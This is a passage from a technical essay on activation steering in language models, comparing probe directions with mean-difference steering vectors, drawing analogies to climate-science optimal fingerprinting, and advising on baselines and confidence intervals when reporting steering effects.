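
They used 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1000τ, where τ is the average noise variance per coordinate, and added the mean difference as the end point. They scaled each vector w to length one and replaced the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where a sets the steering strength. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

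For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, each prompt was a Yelp review cut after 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

A harder push usually has a larger effect, so a vector could look effective just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all the vectors at the same small side effect, K, measured on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, and it is zero if the predictions stay the same. They set K to the value that the mean difference produces at a = 0.1 (a = 0.01 in Gemma, whose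 activations are much longer).

The table shows the ranges over the three models. In the main runs, the texts used to estimate the directions differed from the steering prompts. The sentiment directions, for example, came from up to 120 words of each review. The "matched" columns come from a second set of runs that used the same kind of text for estimation and steering.

| | Truthfulness | Truthfulness, matched | Sentiment | Sentiment, matched |
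|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ for the best probing | 0.3τ to 3τ | 0.3τ to 3τ | τ to 3τ | 3τ to 32τ |
| λ for the strongest steering | 32τ to 316τ | 3τ to 316τ | 10τ to 32τ | 10τ to mean difference |
| Effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.19 to 1.30 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| Effect of the best direction, relative to the mean difference | 1.01 to 1.10 | 1.04 to 1.87 | 1.27 to 1.56 | 0.99 to 1.31 |

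For the last row, they chose the best direction on half of the held-out texts and measured its effect on the other half.

In every model and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Gemma is the extreme case, because its mean difference steers the model but barely works as a probe, with an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

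Sentiment was a partial exception, but mostly before the texts were matched. With full reviews and short prompts, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Most of this gain seems to have come from the mismatch between the texts, since matching them eliminated it in Llama and Gemma and reduced it to 31% in Qwen. The figure of 1.87 for matched truthfulness is also misleading, because it comes from Gemma, where removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by two thirds.

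Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. The separation between probing and steering held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Layers of one model resemble each other, so the results amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations. The separation also held when they rotated activations toward the vector instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could produce the same side effect. The exact best value of λ was much less stable and changed with the layer, the texts and how they applied the vector.

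### Why the best probe need not steer best

The inverse covariance helps a probe by canceling noise in the activation. When we steer, we know exactly what vector we are adding, so there is no noise to cancel. The effect of steering depends on how the later layers respond.

Suppose that a measure of behavior, B, responds linearly to the activation:

B(h + v) = B(h) + gᵀv

The vector g describes how strongly the behavior B depends on each coordinate. The average of B on texts with the concept differs from its average on texts without it by gᵀΔμ. Adding the mean difference to the texts without the concept produces this change, whatever g is. Adding the probe changes the average by gᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, which need not equal gᵀΔμ. In the review example, the mean difference is (6, 3) and the probe is (2, −1). If g were (1, 3), adding the mean difference would raise B by 15, while adding the probe would lower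 it by 1.

The mean difference isn't necessarily the best vector, though. For a small push, the side effect is approximately K = ½vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions on neutral text are to a push in each direction. Maximizing gᵀv at a fixed K gives

v ∝ F⁻¹g

This has the same form as the optimal fingerprint filter, but side effects replace the noise and the response of the behavior replaces the pattern. The covariance of the control texts doesn't appear. At the final layer, ignoring normalization, F is the covariance of the model's output vectors with each token weighted by its probability, so it is closely related to the matrix in Park and colleagues' causal inner product.

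Sadeghi and Becker didn't estimate g, but they tested a simple guess, that the behavior responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. A vector's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is then the cosine between the two multiplied by the ratio of the pushes the side-effect budget allows. At λ = τ, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the allowed push was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as for the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, this predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured effect was 25%. The guess correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. But for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, some intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so other components of the push matter too.

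In the same results, the best probe had a smaller effect than the mean difference, even though it was applied more strongly. This is also evidence against the idea that the later layers read truthfulness the way the best probe does. If they did, g would point along the probe, and the probe would have the largest effect for its length.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, justify the mean difference in another way. They take pairs of activations, h₊ with the behavior and h₋ without it, and find the vector v that minimizes the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean difference. This result needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it concerns only distances between activations. A vector could bring activations closer together without changing behavior.

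Im and Li therefore also compared steering vectors for seven behaviors in Llama-7B-Chat. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the intended answer the highest average probability for all seven. For survival instinct, for example, that probability was 62%, compared with 43% for a vector from a trained classifier. In free-form answers, the mean difference did best for four behaviors and the classifier's vector for three. The classifier's vectors were much shorter, and Im and Li tried multipliers of at most 3. Part of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the steering, so the comparison at equal side effect is better evidence about direction.

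### Moving a direction to another model

Probes and mean differences also differ in how well they transfer between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, transferred probes kept most of their accuracy, while transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own mean differences. In 11 of 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its accuracy.

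This comparison exaggerates the gap, because an AUROC close to 1 changes little even when a probe loses separation. The probes kept 65 to 79% of their separation as measured by d′, and the gap remained in nine of the 12 cases. Nine of the cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The linear maps between models also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the maps.

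A control experiment gives clearer evidence that the two vectors need different treatment. Sadeghi and Becker carried Gemma's mean difference to the other models, where it had almost no steering effect under the rule meant for probes but 62 to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences under the rule for steering vectors. The angle between two vectors can also be a poor guide to their steering effects. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but still had about 70% of its effect.

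### Concepts that researchers can read but not steer

For some concepts and layers, even the mean difference fails to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tries to predict these failures with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct next word gets the highest score. Billa built 24 test concepts with two possible answers each, added the mean difference for one answer, and measured how much that answer's probability rose.

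Across concepts, the correlation between the best logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for a continent raised that continent's probability by 0.77, while vectors for whether a number is odd or even typically had an effect below 0.01. Some of the correlation comes from concepts that score zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models and about 0.5 in the other two.

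The accuracy of ordinary probes did not help in choosing a layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The mean difference is guaranteed to reproduce the natural change in behavior only if the response is linear and the concept influences the output only through the activations we change. At least one of these conditions must fail in the early layers.

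A low logit-lens accuracy doesn't rule out steering either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared the two in 72 combinations of task and model. In ten of them, steering worked although the logit lens did not reveal the answer, and in only three did the lens reveal the answer while steering failed. The paper used function vectors, which steer toward a whole task, so Billa's rule may hold better for vectors that favor one word.

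Steering a model away from errors is harder than steering its choice of words. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied the errors Llama-3.1-8B makes after long reasoning on medical questions that it answers correctly in at least 60% of attempts. A probe could tell these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common class gives 66.7%. A probe could tell them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

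Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from the errors, and none reliably improved its accuracy. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). The steering was strong enough to matter, since it changed 38 to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined in detail. A vector for refusing requests worked in the same setup, so the code was not at fault. How strongly the probe responded to a question was also unrelated to whether steering helped on it (correlation −0.002).

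A likely reason is that correcting an error requires a different change in reasoning for each question, and one fixed vector can't supply all of these changes. The probe may also detect a consequence of the error, and changing that consequence won't necessarily undo the error. At the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, the probe was only 54% accurate, close to guessing.

Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be extremely unlikely if steering improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Liu seems to have calculated this as if the tests were independent, although they used the same questions and mostly the same model. The interval for the main method is more informative, and it includes an improvement of 2 points.

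Probes can still steer. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a judge compared responses steered along probe directions, and its preference for the intended response grew with steering strength in 30 of 32 model-concept combinations. The test didn't compare probes with mean differences, so it is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probes can steer, but usually less well than mean differences do.

### When the response isn't linear

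Optimal fingerprinting also assumes a linear response. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, derive the method from response theory, which predicts how a system's average behavior changes under a small outside influence. For each forcing, a Green's function G describes how the climate responds over time to a brief pulse of it. The total response adds up the effects of all past forcing:

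response at time t = ∫ G(t − s) × forcing(s) ds, over all earlier times s

This response is the fingerprint. The derivation has no scaling factors because they all equal 1 if the simulation is perfect and includes every forcing. Lucarini and Chekroun confirmed this in a simple climate model with 37 bands of latitude, warmed by carbon dioxide and cooled by regional aerosols. Across 100 runs, the intervals for both factors were centered on 1.

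The theory also shows when fingerprinting can fail. Strong forcings, or forcings that modify each other's effects, break the linear approximation. Near a tipping point, disturbances die away slowly and a small forcing can have a very large effect. A simulation whose natural variability differs from the Earth's can produce a distorted fingerprint.

Steering has counterparts to most of these problems. Strong steering can move activations far from anything the model normally produces, and two steering vectors can interact. The closest equivalent to a tipping point would be a steering strength at which the model suddenly starts refusing or producing nonsense.

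Small pushes seem to behave roughly as linear theory predicts. In Gemma, a push ten times as strong had about 100 times the side effect, as expected if K grows with the square of the strength. But Liu found that steering along the more accurate probe raised accuracy by 1.5 points at one strength, which was not significant, and lowered it by 3.8 points at a higher one.

The response can also depend on the prompt. On questions where the model already preferred the intended answer, Im and Li found that steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. If the same g applied to the log-odds of the answer on every question, a push that helped on some questions couldn't hurt on others.

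Some apparent nonlinearity comes from the choice of scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98%. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities change with steering strength. As the strength increases, the probabilities of unrelated words start to fall while those of the target words are still rising, so a moderate increase can make steering more focused.

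We can test for curvature by pushing in both directions. Suppose a push raises the log-odds of a positive word by 0.5, and the reverse push lowers them by 0.3. The linear part of the effect is half the difference between the two changes, (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, and the curved part is half their sum, (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1. For two vectors, the interaction is

B(both) − B(first only) − B(second only) + B(neither)

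Lucarini and Chekroun handle interactions between forcings by adding a fingerprint for each pair, which keeps the regression linear. Researchers could treat pairs of steering vectors the same way. If activations lie on a strongly curved surface, steering in a straight line may be unsuitable. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that steering along curved paths helps most in such cases.

The perfect-model result also suggests a scaling factor for steering. We add the full mean difference to texts without the concept and divide the average change in behavior by the natural difference in behavior between texts with and without the concept. If the response is linear and the concept acts only through the activation we change, this ratio is 1. A ratio of 0.3 would mean that the vector reproduces 30% of the natural difference, because the response is nonlinear or because the concept also acts through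 other tokens.

### Rerunning the system itself

Interpretability researchers with access to a language model have one large advantage over climate scientists, because they can intervene on the system they study. Attribution is a causal claim, and Lucarini and Chekroun base it on interventions, in which one changes a single cause and observes the result. Climate scientists can intervene only on a simulation, so any errors in the simulation carry over into their results.

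*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a mean difference at every token of a response and had the model always choose its most probable next token. Without random sampling, any difference between two runs on the same prompt comes from the steering. The paper also included runs at zero strength to check whether the setup reproduced the original responses. We can then measure the effect of steering on each prompt by subtracting the unsteered result from the steered one, without estimating Σ. If the model samples its tokens at random, we have to average over repeated runs.

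Steering with a vector gives strong evidence about what the vector does, but the vector may still contain other concepts. Some behaviors also change when almost any vector is added, so a steering effect needs to be compared with the effects of other vectors.

### Reporting a steering effect

Sadeghi and Becker made such a comparison when they steered models toward saying "I don't know". They asked 4,000 factual questions and computed the mean difference between the questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts and the rest. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model rarely repeated it, and confident if it nearly always did. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points. The random vector had the same side effect on neutral text.

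| Original answer | Vector | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident error | Mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | Mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering with the mean difference clearly has a larger effect than steering with a random vector. When the model had given the correct answer in another attempt, the mean difference corrected 11, 3 and 3% of the errors in the three models, and the random vector corrected 6, 6 and 9%. Without the random baseline, the corrections might have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

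The random vectors should have side effects of similar size to the steering vector's, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. There should also be enough of them for a Monte Carlo test. Liu compared the damage from removing an error direction with that from removing ten random ones, and reports a p-value below 0.02. With ten comparisons, a p-value based on ranking alone can't be below 1/11, or about 0.09, so the smaller figure must depend on an assumed distribution.

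Mean differences computed with shuffled labels are a more demanding baseline than uniformly random vectors, because they tend to lie along the same noisy directions as a real mean difference. A uniformly random vector in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along those directions.

The confidence interval for the steering effect should be computed from the change on each prompt. We resample the prompts, keeping related ones together, and recompute the average change each time. For Llama, the effect was 44 points on 180 uncertain errors. If steering never turned an "I don't know" back into an answer, the 95% interval is about 44 ± 7 points, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

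That interval treats the vector as fixed. A new set of training texts would give a different vector, so a claim about the method also needs to account for how much the effect varies between vectors. To estimate this spread, we can resample the training templates, recompute the vector, reset its strength to give the same level of side effect, and steer again. Estimation error makes the effect vary and also weakens it. In the earlier example with 50 texts per class, the estimate had a cosine of 0.71 with its target. At a fixed length and with a linear response, it would have on average 71% of the exact direction's effect. A resampled vector would have only 58%, because resampling adds a second error to the original one. The resampled effects would therefore be centered too low, so their spread is more useful than their average.

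As with probes, the prompts used to choose λ, the layer and the strength should be separate from those used for the final estimate. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that an intermediate direction had to beat the mean difference by at least 10% on new prompts, and that the interval for the gain had to exclude zero. The gain for truthfulness in Qwen was 9.6%, so they counted it as a failure.

A report of the Llama result could read: "At layer 14, with a side effect of 0.0012 nats on neutral text, adding the mean difference raised the rate of 'I don't know' answers among 180 uncertain errors by 44 percentage points (95% interval about 37 to 52), compared with 7 points for one random vector. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of training texts."
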